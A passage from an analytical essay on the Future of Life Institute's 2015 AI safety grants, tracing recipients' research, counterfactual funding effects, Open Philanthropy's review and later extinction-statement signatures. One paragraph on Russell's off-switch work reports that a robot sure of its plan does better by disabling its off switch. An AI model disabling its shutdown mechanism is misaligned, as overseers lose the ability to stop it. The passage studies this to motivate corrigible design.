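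The later work on thresholds makes this an adapted direction, because Dietterich used scores and tests he already had to make another system act safely. This meets the standard that Open Philanthropy's remarks suggest, since he took up an open problem in reliability with familiar tools. His concern came before the grant, so FLI's funding changed his research more than his views.

### Liang's systems that know when to abstain

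Before the grant, Liang worked mostly on getting computers to understand language. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the three aims of his proposal: systems that cope with changed conditions, systems that learn the reasons behind correct answers, and systems that detect their own failures while running.

For the first, he proposed minimax optimization, which means choosing the model whose worst result is least bad. Suppose one driving system makes errors on 2% of decisions in clear weather and 30% in snow, while another makes errors on 6% and 9%. If 95% of days are clear, the first system averages 3.4% errors and the second about 6.2%, so ordinary training would favor the first. Minimax would favor the second because its worst error rate is 9% rather than 30%.

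The failure-detection work produced two papers in 2016. In one, Khani and colleagues described a system that either answers correctly or declines to answer. It considers every interpretation that fits its training examples and answers only if they all agree. For example, if it has learned "capital of Texas" and "rivers in Utah" only as whole phrases, it cannot tell which word in the first phrase refers to the state, so it should decline to interpret "capital of Utah". If it also learns "rivers in Texas", it can work out each part, and every remaining interpretation gives the same answer. The guarantee holds only if the true interpretation is among those the system considers. The researchers tested the system on a standard set of questions about US geography.

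In the other paper, Jacob Steinhardt and Liang estimated a system's error rate without knowing any correct answers. In a simplified case, three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions. Their mistakes are independent, and each is right more than half the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Their accuracies must then be 90%, 80% and 70%. If the first program later became less accurate, it would agree less often with the other two, and an engineer could notice the drop without checking any answers. But if the programs tend to make the same mistakes, they agree too often and the estimates come out too high.

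Liang thought average accuracy was a poor measure of safety. He asked what anyone should do with "an 80 percent reliable system", and wanted a program that would admit when it didn't know how many painkillers a user should take. In Kumar's profile he also discussed influence functions, which trace how a single training example affects a particular prediction. His 2017 paper on them with Pang Wei Koh is about explaining predictions, which was not one of his three aims, so the research moved on from the proposal.

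Liang's work was also an adapted direction. Khani and colleagues worked on a language problem of the kind Liang already studied, but they required something new of the system. Liang's paper with Steinhardt was further from his earlier subject. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had his own FLI grant for the summer program, so some of the interest in safety may have come from Steinhardt. He, Liang and Dietterich also organized a workshop on reliable machine learning in June 2016 with two MIRI researchers and another FLI winner, Adrian Weller. FLI's profiles of Liang and Dietterich credit both with the judgment that "a research community is coalescing nicely" around these questions, probably because of a copying error in one profile.

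### Conitzer's moral judgments

Conitzer worked on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, and on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, Kumar (2016) lists him as a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy. Conitzer asked FLI to fund a system that could make plausible moral judgments.

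Conitzer started from the view that most AI systems judge an action only by its consequences, while people also care about rights, promises, roles and intentions. Suppose a man can keep $10 or give it to a woman who is either a stranger or someone who lent him $10 yesterday. A program that compares only the final sums will treat the two cases alike, but most people would not. His team planned to find out which features of a situation matter to people by reading moral philosophy, running surveys and applying machine learning to people's judgments.

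The next step was to combine those judgments, and his earlier work was useful for this. Suppose three people rank three duties: keeping a promise, protecting privacy and preventing a small injury. The first ranks them in that order. The second puts privacy first, then injury, then the promise. The third puts injury first, then the promise, then privacy. Two of the three rank the promise above privacy, two rank privacy above injury, and two rank injury above the promise. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent ranking, so the designer needs another rule, and every rule has faults.

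The first paper, "Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence", was due to appear at a conference in early 2017, in a category that includes speculative ideas. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed it in 2016 as a preliminary version. Conitzer also wrote an article for *Prospect* magazine asking where the philosophical scrutiny of AI was. A July 2016 article on FLI's site introduced the project with the example of a car that must hit a child, a tree or another vehicle.

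Conitzer's project is the clearest new direction among the six. He applied his own tools to moral judgment, which was a new use for them. Moral judgment was less new to the team, because he worked with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a moral philosopher. The project also less clearly counts as work on control or reliability, since a machine can have excellent moral judgment and still break down or resist its operators.

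Of the six, only Conitzer, Liang and Platzer had no known connection to AI risk before they applied. Each received a different verdict, so lacking an earlier connection does not predict whether a researcher changed direction.

### Russell's cooperative game

Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and the machine learns to get a high score. In the inverse version, the machine infers that function from what people do. Brian Ziebart, another FLI winner, had published on it in 2008.

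In the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, Russell wrote that the core of his approach would be a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, presented this extension in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in June 2016.

They saw two flaws in the older method. A robot that copies a person's reward function might learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to fetch it for the person, which is easy to fix by making the robot's aim the person's reward. The older method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible and ignores the robot, but someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, explains, and shows where the spare coffee is.

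They therefore defined a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. Both receive the same reward, but only H knows what it depends on. The game has these elements:

- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the possible values of θ, a number or set of numbers that describes what the human wants.
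- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- *P*₀, the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts in a random state with a random value of θ, and only the human sees θ. On each turn both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with the reward *t* turns ahead multiplied by γᵗ. Both players gain when the robot learns θ, so the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn without being told to. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the same definition and makes the same point about the human's incentive to be informative.

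Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely and that γ is 1.

The robot should act on its average estimate of θ, written *m*. Ninety paperclips are worth 90*m*, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), and 50 of each are always worth 50. So 90 paperclips are best only if *m* is above 5/9, and 90 staples only if it is below 4/9.

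In the first case, the human ignores the robot and makes two paperclips whenever θ is above one half. The robot infers that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, averages these to 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. This works well if θ is 0.9 but badly if she barely prefers paperclips. The table shows her two sensible choices when θ is 0.52.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
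| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own turn but gains 3.20 on the robot's. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two paperclips leads to 92θ and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If the robot knows that she follows this rule, it can infer from one of each that θ is close to one half, and its best reply is then to make 50 of each.

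The gain is never more than 5 and on average raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27. The example shows that an expert's best demonstration is not always the best lesson. The researchers found the same pattern when a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert went straight to the best spot, so the robot learned little about the rest. The robot's estimate improved when a teaching demonstration visited both good areas.

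They also proved that the game is easier to solve than most games with hidden information. In general, each player in such a game may need to reason about everything the other has seen. Here θ is the only hidden information, so the best strategies can depend on just the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ. This reduces the game to a problem for a single decision maker who cannot see part of the state, though such problems can still be very hard.

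The best strategies also assume the two players agree beforehand on what each action will mean. A real person might make one of each out of boredom, and the robot would draw the wrong conclusion. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

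*AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) describes a later paper by Russell's group that applied the same idea to an off switch. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected gain is 2. If it announces the plan and leaves the switch working, a person who knows her own interests will stop the bad plan and allow the good one, so the expected gain is 6. A robot certain that its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and if she might press the switch by mistake, it does better by disabling the switch. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch working, but this result depends on the person judging the plan correctly.

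Russell's research was an adapted direction, but he had chosen it before applications opened, when he proposed inverse reinforcement learning as the remedy in his Puerto Rico slides. The step from machines that learn by watching people to machines that cooperate with them seems to have come with the grant, or at least with the proposal. The second half of the project was about how people and machines with limited time to think should make moral decisions, and none of the three papers listed in 2016 is clearly about that. One, on search methods for planning, appears from its title to belong to his ordinary AI research.

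The grant may have changed the people around Russell more than him. In spring 2016 he and two Berkeley colleagues taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI". About 20 doctoral students from several fields and five undergraduates took it, and the group kept meeting every week. Counting only the 37 winners leaves out anyone FLI recruited this way.

### Whether federal funders would have paid

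In its grant call, the Future of Life Institute said it wanted to fund work that would otherwise "go unperformed" because it was long-term, speculative, non-commercial or outside the mainstream. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation or DARPA, though it allowed for "inevitable overlaps".

Liang's federal funding is the easiest to confirm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Percy Liang* lists fellowships from Microsoft in 2014 and the Sloan Foundation in 2015, then a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2016, while his FLI grant was running. So he could win federal money for his research, but the profile doesn't give the subject of the CAREER award, and it is unclear whether the NSF was paying for the same work as FLI.

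Platzer's project fits FLI's rule worst. Engineers had already used his tool on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, so it is hard to call the work too speculative for a federal agency. Veloso's service robots also had obvious practical uses. Dietterich's project fits the rule somewhat better. In January 2016 he gave a talk on uses of AI that included detecting fraud and insider threats, which are natural applications of anomaly detection and of interest to governments. But his aim of guaranteeing safety against things nobody had anticipated was less conventional. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the published version of his presidential address to AAAI, focuses mainly on robustness to a lack of knowledge about the world, so by then the subject was hardly outside the mainstream.

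Conitzer's and Russell's projects fit the rule best. Conitzer's was a program that makes moral judgments, and Russell's was a mathematical theory of machines that don't know their own goal. Either would have been an unusual request in 2015.

None of this shows that the other five lacked federal money for similar work. The National Science Foundation publishes its awards by investigator, and a search there, along with the acknowledgments in each person's papers from 2012 to 2015, would show much of the funding they had. FLI holds better evidence, because it made every finalist list all current and pending support, but it has not published those lists.

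## What would have happened without the money

Lists of federal awards can show what other money a winner had, but not what the winner would have done if FLI had rejected the application. Open Philanthropy's staff tried to judge that in a review published on 1 April 2017, about a year and a half into the grants.

Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the two funders' total. Its staff thought this share had probably added relatively little to the program's benefits, since FLI would have run the competition on Musk's $6 million anyway. That judgment applies only to Open Philanthropy's share. Without Musk's money there would have been no competition, and the staff judged the winning projects separately.

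### The 2017 review

The staff sorted most of the projects into groups.

| Projects | What the staff thought of them | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | No view given |
| 9 | Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself | Unlikely |
| 6 | Policy and strategy work that Open Philanthropy would probably not have paid for | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
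| 8 | Run by people in the effective altruism community | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| 2 | The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, both likely to be valuable | No view given |

If no project is in two groups, these add up to 29 of the 37, and the staff gave no view on the other eight. The four and the nine are separate, because the review introduces the nine as "other" projects. Other groups could overlap. Cotton-Barratt, for instance, worked at an effective altruist organization and proposed to study research strategy, so he could fit two of them. But leaving out the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program reduces the ten winners from the AI-risk community to eight, which matches the staff's figure and suggests that the staff kept those groups apart.

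The nine projects are the best evidence in the review that the money changed what researchers did. But Open Philanthropy's staff put a project in this group only if they also found it promising. A project that existed only because of FLI's grant but seemed unpromising to them would be in another group, perhaps the eight without a verdict, so nine is closer to a minimum than a total. At the other extreme, if everyone in the effective altruism group would have gone ahead without the grants and nobody else would have, the grants made the difference for 29 projects.

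Open Philanthropy's staff might have paid for the nine projects themselves and still thought them unlikely to happen without FLI, because they were judging with what they knew in 2017. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority only in March 2015, and FLI's was the first formal call for proposals in the field, so without it the staff might never have heard of some of these researchers. In those cases, FLI's contribution included finding the researchers as well as funding them.

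By 2017 Open Philanthropy had also made separate grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and the summer program. Since another donor was willing to fund both within two years, FLI's money may only have made some of that work happen sooner.

The staff had "relatively low confidence" in these judgments because they had not evaluated the projects in depth. They also left most projects unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether Conitzer, for example, is among the nine, or compare the staff's opinion of a project with the papers it produced.

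The reviewers, including Dewey, had helped to run the program they were judging. Lempel had helped to design the final budgets. Amodei argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten advanced. Four of those won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew. The staff thought, but were not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him, so they gave Open Philanthropy most of the credit for the four grants. The reviewers had good reason to see value in the projects, which makes it more telling that they called only nine both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise.

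Open Philanthropy's contribution is easier to trace. When it decided to give, about eight of the 37 projects were "below the bar" for funding. Eight average project grants come to about $1.19 million, almost exactly what it gave. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that FLI would otherwise have funded the proposals its money paid for. By 2017 its staff were less sure, because the panel might have kept some of the eight by cutting other projects' budgets. They judged from the first-year reports that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The recipients wrote those reports, so this is a lenient test, but it suggests that the projects near the cutoff were not much worse than the rest.

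### What $60,000 a year could change

Many three-year projects received roughly $60,000 a year, less than the staff expected one graduate student to cost. But because FLI limited overhead to 15%, the grants paid for more research than their size suggests. If the 15% applied to direct costs, about $52,000 of the $60,000 went to the project itself. A federal agency would have had to pay about $78,000 for the same work at a university that added 50% for overhead.

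$60,000 a year would hardly redirect a professor with a running laboratory, whose other grants and students are tied to existing projects, but it might redirect a student. A first-year doctoral student has no research program to abandon, so a professor who can cover most of the student's costs can start that student on a new problem without changing much else. The professor's publications would then change only modestly, while the student might build a career on the subject.

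Because of how FLI received its funding, it issued the three-year awards as consecutive one-year grants. Open Philanthropy concluded from recipients' feedback and Dewey's own experience that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan work, hire, and get a university to approve plans. The review calls this a minor lesson, but it seems more important for redirecting research, because a professor who is sure of only one year's money can't safely promise a new student three years on an unfamiliar topic. It is safer for that professor to spend the money on work that would continue without it.

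### The price of a new direction

Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates this from the records of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists propose most of the research that NIH funds, but NIH also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children.

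These calls are a reasonable comparison for FLI's. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, as saying that his institute used such calls partly to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

Myers first measured how far each call was from each scientist's earlier work, using an algorithm that compares the text of the call with the text of the scientist's papers and adds up the topics they share. A shared topic counts for more if it appears often in both texts and is rare in the literature as a whole. All else equal, a topic that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score.

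Myers then looked at who applied. The data covered about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Calls differed in how much money they offered and how close they were to a given scientist's work, so he could estimate how much each factor affected whether scientists applied, and therefore how much extra money would make up for a call being further from their work.

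A large pot of money attracts more rivals, which makes it less attractive to each applicant, so a simple comparison understates how strongly money attracts scientists. To correct for this, Myers predicted the number of rivals from how close other scientists' work was to the call, assuming that their closeness affected a scientist's decision only through competition. The correction raised the estimated effect of money by about 70% to 90%, depending on how he measured closeness.

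Even so, money had a weak effect on what scientists studied. *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of an early version of Myers's paper. Getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

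The appendix illustrates how small that difference is with the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be further away, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses would be further still. Each step is roughly one standard deviation, and most outsiders would put all four projects in the same specialty.

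Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to make a larger change of 30%, which is more than NIH pays through any of its common grant types. Scientists' closeness to a call mattered much more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

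Myers also asked whether winning a grant changed what scientists went on to publish. Winners may be better or keener than losers, so he compared scientists whose proposals had received the same score from the same NIH panel. Panels are organized by scientific subject, but the money comes from institutes organized mainly by disease, so one of two equally scored proposals can win because its institute has more money left that year. Myers found that winners published more than losers, and that their papers were closer to the aims of the targeted call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

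Taken at face value, Myers's estimates suggest that FLI's money led to very little change. The average project grant was about $149,000 over its whole life and the largest was $342,727, so Myers's $4 million is 27 times the average and 12 times the largest. The comparison is rough, because Myers measured the money in a whole competition, and FLI's pot of about $7 million was larger than that of a typical NIH call. But about 300 people applied to FLI, so before the first round the average applicant could expect about $22,000, after allowing for the chance of getting nothing. Few people would drop a subject they knew well for that amount.

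Redirecting researchers probably took less money in FLI's case. Myers notes that individual pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, while a computer scientist who changes problems can usually keep the same computers. The other obstacles he describes, such as specialized knowledge and a liking for one's own subject, apply to computer scientists too. FLI's call was also much broader than an NIH call, so a researcher in verification or machine learning could apply without changing topic much. This made applying easier, but only because it required less change.

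The estimate also describes scientists in general. Myers's data included about 140,000 potential applicants, most of whom had no wish to change subject, and he estimated how much money it would take to persuade them. FLI needed only 37 people and could choose from those who already wanted to work on the subject but had no money for it, for whom a small grant might be enough. Among the six winners whose research before and after the grant has been compared, Conitzer took the clearest new direction, with a $200,000 project on moral judgment. That sum is unlikely to have persuaded him to take up a subject that didn't already attract him, so he had probably wanted to work on it and the grant let him.

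If so, FLI's money mostly helped people move in a direction they already favored. That is weaker recruitment than changing someone's mind, but it could still have changed what research got done. It also fits the fact that four of those six adapted their earlier methods to a new safety problem.

*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023), another study of health research, compares NIH with the European Union's research programs, using both the descriptions of funded projects and the papers that followed. Strategic funding clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. FLI's list of project titles therefore likely overstates how much the research changed, even if no applicant deliberately relabelled anything.

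FLI's winners learned of their awards in mid-2015. If the effect faded as quickly among computer scientists as Myers found it did among NIH's scientists, it would have worn off by about 2019 or 2020.

### Effects that may not have needed the grants

FLI's conference and letter cost far less than the grants, and the publicity from them alone could have produced some of what Open Philanthropy credited to the program.

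The count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops depends most directly on the grants, since FLI was counting the work of people it paid. The papers come to little more than one per award in about 18 months, which is modest given that many recipients led teams and published regularly before 2015. The workshop figure includes events that a recipient only attended.

The 2016 workshop that Steinhardt organized with Dietterich, Liang and Weller is a stronger candidate for something that happened because of the grant. It was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. According to the review, the grant supported the workshop and the workshop helped build the field. The praise comes from a friendly source, because Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The organizers might also have held the workshop without the grant, since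 a room at a conference costs little and Steinhardt was already interested in the subject.

The open letter probably influenced the National Science Foundation more than the grants did. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF program director, consulted Russell, and as a result the NSF published *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* (2015), a public letter announcing to researchers that its Robust Intelligence program intended to support research on systems that monitor and assess themselves.

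The NSF dated its letter 28 August 2015, four days before FLI's projects were due to start, so no research paid for by FLI can have influenced it. FLI's call for proposals in January or its list of winners in July might have influenced it, but the open letter's influence is better documented. Russell's part in the NSF letter's wording is also well supported, though nobody has shown how much of the final text came from him or whether the NSF would have chosen the subject without him.

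The NSF's announcement also weakens the case that the grants were necessary. Liang had asked FLI to pay for systems that detect their own failures, and by the end of August 2015 the NSF was inviting proposals for work close to that. A researcher turned down by FLI in July could have taken a similar idea to the NSF, a much larger funder, within months. The success of FLI's letter may have helped make that funding available, and so made some of FLI's own grants easier to replace.

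The claim about DARPA is the weakest. DARPA ran a program on "explainable artificial intelligence", and Open Philanthropy's staff believed it might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but they said they had no specific information about a causal connection. The subjects overlap, since Veloso's grant was for robots that explain their decisions. But researchers had been building systems that could explain their conclusions long before FLI existed, and a military agency has its own reasons to want a machine's advice explained before anyone acts on it. Without a document or a witness, the only evidence for a connection is the overlap in subject and timing.

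The staff also had the impression that press articles on the dangers of advanced AI had become more accurate and more sympathetic to people worried about them. They didn't know how large the change was or how much FLI had to do with it. Musk's name probably attracted reporters more than any of the 37 projects did.

The review nevertheless raised its estimate of how much influence academics such as Russell might have over what the NSF and DARPA ask for. If that is right, one well-placed adviser could redirect more research than several small grants, because a federal call reaches universities across the country. Russell didn't need an FLI grant to advise the agencies, and he had been warning about AI since 2014.

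### The applicants who lost

About 260 people applied to FLI and received nothing. Their later work is the closest available evidence of what the winners would have done without the money. If most of the strong applicants among them were working on AI safety by 2018, the grants were less important than they look. If most had gone back to their earlier subjects, the money probably mattered.

Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be unfair. The panel chose the better proposals and probably the more committed people, so winners would have been more likely to stay with the subject even if nobody had been paid. The best comparison is between those who only just won and those who only just lost, as in Myers's study. The obvious groups to compare are the eight projects that won only because of Open Philanthropy's money and the proposals ranked just below them.

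Someone with the names of the applicants who narrowly won or lost could count each person's safety papers for three years before 2015 and for several years afterward. Suppose three of the eight narrow winners and two of the eight narrow losers moved toward safety problems. The grants would then explain roughly one of the winners' three moves, and a general rise in interest would explain the other two.

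But eight people on each side is a very small sample. The groups would have to differ by about five people, such as seven against two, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding every finalist would enlarge the sample, but it would also bring in people whose proposals were further apart in quality.

Amodei's ten proposals offer another small test. All ten apparently reached the second round because the same person argued for them, and then four won and at least four lost. It would also be worth following the researchers who withdrew between the rounds. If they did the research anyway with other money, it didn't depend on FLI. If they never returned to it, the field may have lost some good people because of the terms of the grants.

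Comparing funded and rejected applicants would isolate the effect of the money better than any other available method, because the rejected applicants had read the same call, heard the same publicity and thought about the subject long enough to write a proposal. But because both groups had read the call, the comparison would miss any effect it had on them. FLI might have recruited, without paying them, some applicants who were rejected but kept working on safety. Rejection could also have discouraged some people, as Open Philanthropy had feared, which would make the grants look more effective than they were.

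Rejected applicants are hard to identify from outside, because researchers seldom list failed applications and Open Philanthropy said it could not share rejected proposals. One possible lead is that Open Philanthropy reported two proposals on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, but FLI's list of awards has only one winner there, Cotton-Barratt. The second proposal may have been rejected, or its lead researcher may have won under another institution's name.

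FLI collected the names, the proposals and the panel's rankings in 2015, so it could run the comparison itself and publish the totals without identifying any unsuccessful applicants.

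## What the recipients did and said afterwards

FLI keeps its ranking of the 2015 applicants private, but the winners of its 2015 and 2018 grant competitions are public. Of the 37 winners in 2015, only Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford won again in 2018.

### The rest of Musk's money

After the 2015 awards, FLI expected to have about $4 million of Musk's $10 million left. It opened a second round in December 2017. In the call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, FLI wrote that the field had expanded since the first round. This time it wanted work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can apply its abilities across many fields as people do.

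According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and FLI gave $2 million to ten of them. That is about one team in 18, compared with one in eight in 2015. Applications fell by about 40% even though the field had grown. The narrower subject probably explains much of the drop, and by 2018 a safety researcher could also apply to Open Philanthropy.

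*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten awards, totaling $2,000,036. The two largest, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe, who studied how governments might manage advanced AI, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of universal machine intelligence. The table subtracts both rounds from Musk's pledge, assuming that all of Open Philanthropy's money went to first-round projects.

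| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| First-round awards, as FLI recommended them | $6,704,830 |
| Open Philanthropy's part of those awards | $1,186,000 |
| Musk's part of those awards | $5,518,830 |
| Second-round awards, all from Musk | $2,000,036 |
| Musk's money in both rounds | $7,518,866 |
| Remainder of the $10 million | $2,481,134 |

If FLI's later figure of $6.5 million for the first round is right, the remainder is closer to $2.7 million. Neither Conn's announcement nor the annual report accounts for it. FLI may have spent some of it on reviewing and running the program, or left it in the donor-advised fund, or Musk may have paid less than he promised. Conn wrote that Musk had "pledged" the $10 million, while Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* calls it a donation. It is safe to say that about three-quarters of the $10 million reached researchers, but not that Musk paid all of it.

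FLI announced another multi-year grant program in July 2021, but the funding came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so it doesn't explain what happened to Musk's money.

### Who signed the 2023 statement on extinction

The open letter of 2015 was too mild to show what its signers feared. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gave researchers a much clearer choice with its *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to say how likely extinction was, but an academic who thought the idea silly had no reason to sign.

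At least seven of the 20 academic computer scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement: Stuart Russell, Vincent Conitzer, Bart Selman, Michael Wellman, Brian Ziebart, Andre Platzer and Moshe Vardi. FLI had recommended $1,170,924 for these seven, or 34% of the money it recommended for the 20. Others may have signed, because this count covers only the several hundred names the Center's page displays before the "Show More" button.

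Of those seven, only Russell had clearly stated a long-term concern before he applied. Selman's view was unclear in 2015, but his signature shows what he thought by 2023.

The people closest to FLI in 2015 did not sign more often than others, though one would expect them to have done so if that year's events had won people over.

| Group of computer scientists (a person can be in several) | Number | Signed in 2023 |
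|---|---|---|
| Early signers of the 2015 open letter | 9 | 3 |
| Not among the early signers | 11 | 4 |
| Went to Puerto Rico | 6 | 2 |
| Did not go | 14 | 5 |
| Served on the 2008–09 AAAI panel | 5 | 2 |
| No known earlier connection to AI risk | 9 | 3 |

About a third of each group signed. Conitzer, Platzer and Ziebart, the three with no known earlier connection, together received $534,247, or 8% of all the money FLI awarded. They are the best candidates for people whose beliefs changed after a grant.

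Evans, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Katja Grace, four of the ten winners from the AI-risk community, also signed. So did Ramana Kumar, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. The community's rate of 40% is hardly above the computer scientists' 35%, which seems odd given that the community had worried about extinction for years. Some of its members had presumably left the field, or didn't bother to sign in support of a cause they were already identified with, so a missing signature is weak evidence of doubt.

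### People who changed their minds without a grant

By May 2023, many people who had never received anything from FLI were worried about AI. Four deep-learning researchers had signed the 2015 letter but led no funded project. Three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed the extinction statement, while the fourth, Yann LeCun, has dismissed such fears. ChatGPT, released six months before the statement, must have alarmed far more computer scientists than a grant program that had ended years earlier.

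The AAAI panel of 2008–09 allows a closer comparison because it had been mostly skeptical. Five of its 25 members won FLI grants in 2015, and two of those five (40%), Selman and Wellman, signed in 2023. At least four of the other 20 (20%) also signed: Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, David McAllester and Sheila McIlraith.

The gap looks large, but in a group this small it could easily be due to chance. Six signers picked at random from the 25 would include at least two of the five winners about 34% of the time. The winners had also chosen to apply, so they were probably already more interested in the subject. Horvitz and Selman had co-chaired the panel, and by 2023 both had signed a warning about the danger it had played down, though only one of them had received FLI money ($24,950).

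In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Answering a survey takes less nerve than signing a public statement, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 35% of FLI-funded computer scientists who signed. But these figures don't suggest that the 2015 winners ended up more worried than their field.

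### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

FLI itself issued two other public statements, which demanded more. One, in March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the names, includes Russell and Conitzer. More of the 20 may have signed, since the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures.

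In October 2025 FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI would be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* put the initial support at more than 1,000 experts and public figures, and the count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Russell is the only 2015 winner whose signature is certain. FLI named him in its release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and his name comes third on the front page, according to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

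The recipient whose commitment is easiest to trace needed the least persuading. The complete lists of signatories are needed to determine how many of the others signed either document, so it would be a mistake to conclude that support fell as the demands grew.

### Russell: from an argument to an institution

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, a year after his FLI award. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million, roughly 16 times what FLI had recommended for him. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* presented the idea behind his FLI project to general readers.

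Several people around Russell took up the subject too. Russell, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, three of the four researchers who introduced the cooperative game between a human and a robot, signed the extinction statement. Hadfield-Menell was a student when they introduced the game and a professor at MIT by 2023. Mark Nitzberg, the center's executive director, also signed. The FLI grant probably helped pay for some of this early work, but the center's much larger budget came from other sources, which would likely have funded it without the grant, given Russell's reputation.

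His opinion of the danger has changed less than his opinion of what governments should do about it. In 2014 he thought restricting basic AI research would be infeasible and misdirected. Ten years later he co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), he complained that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do.

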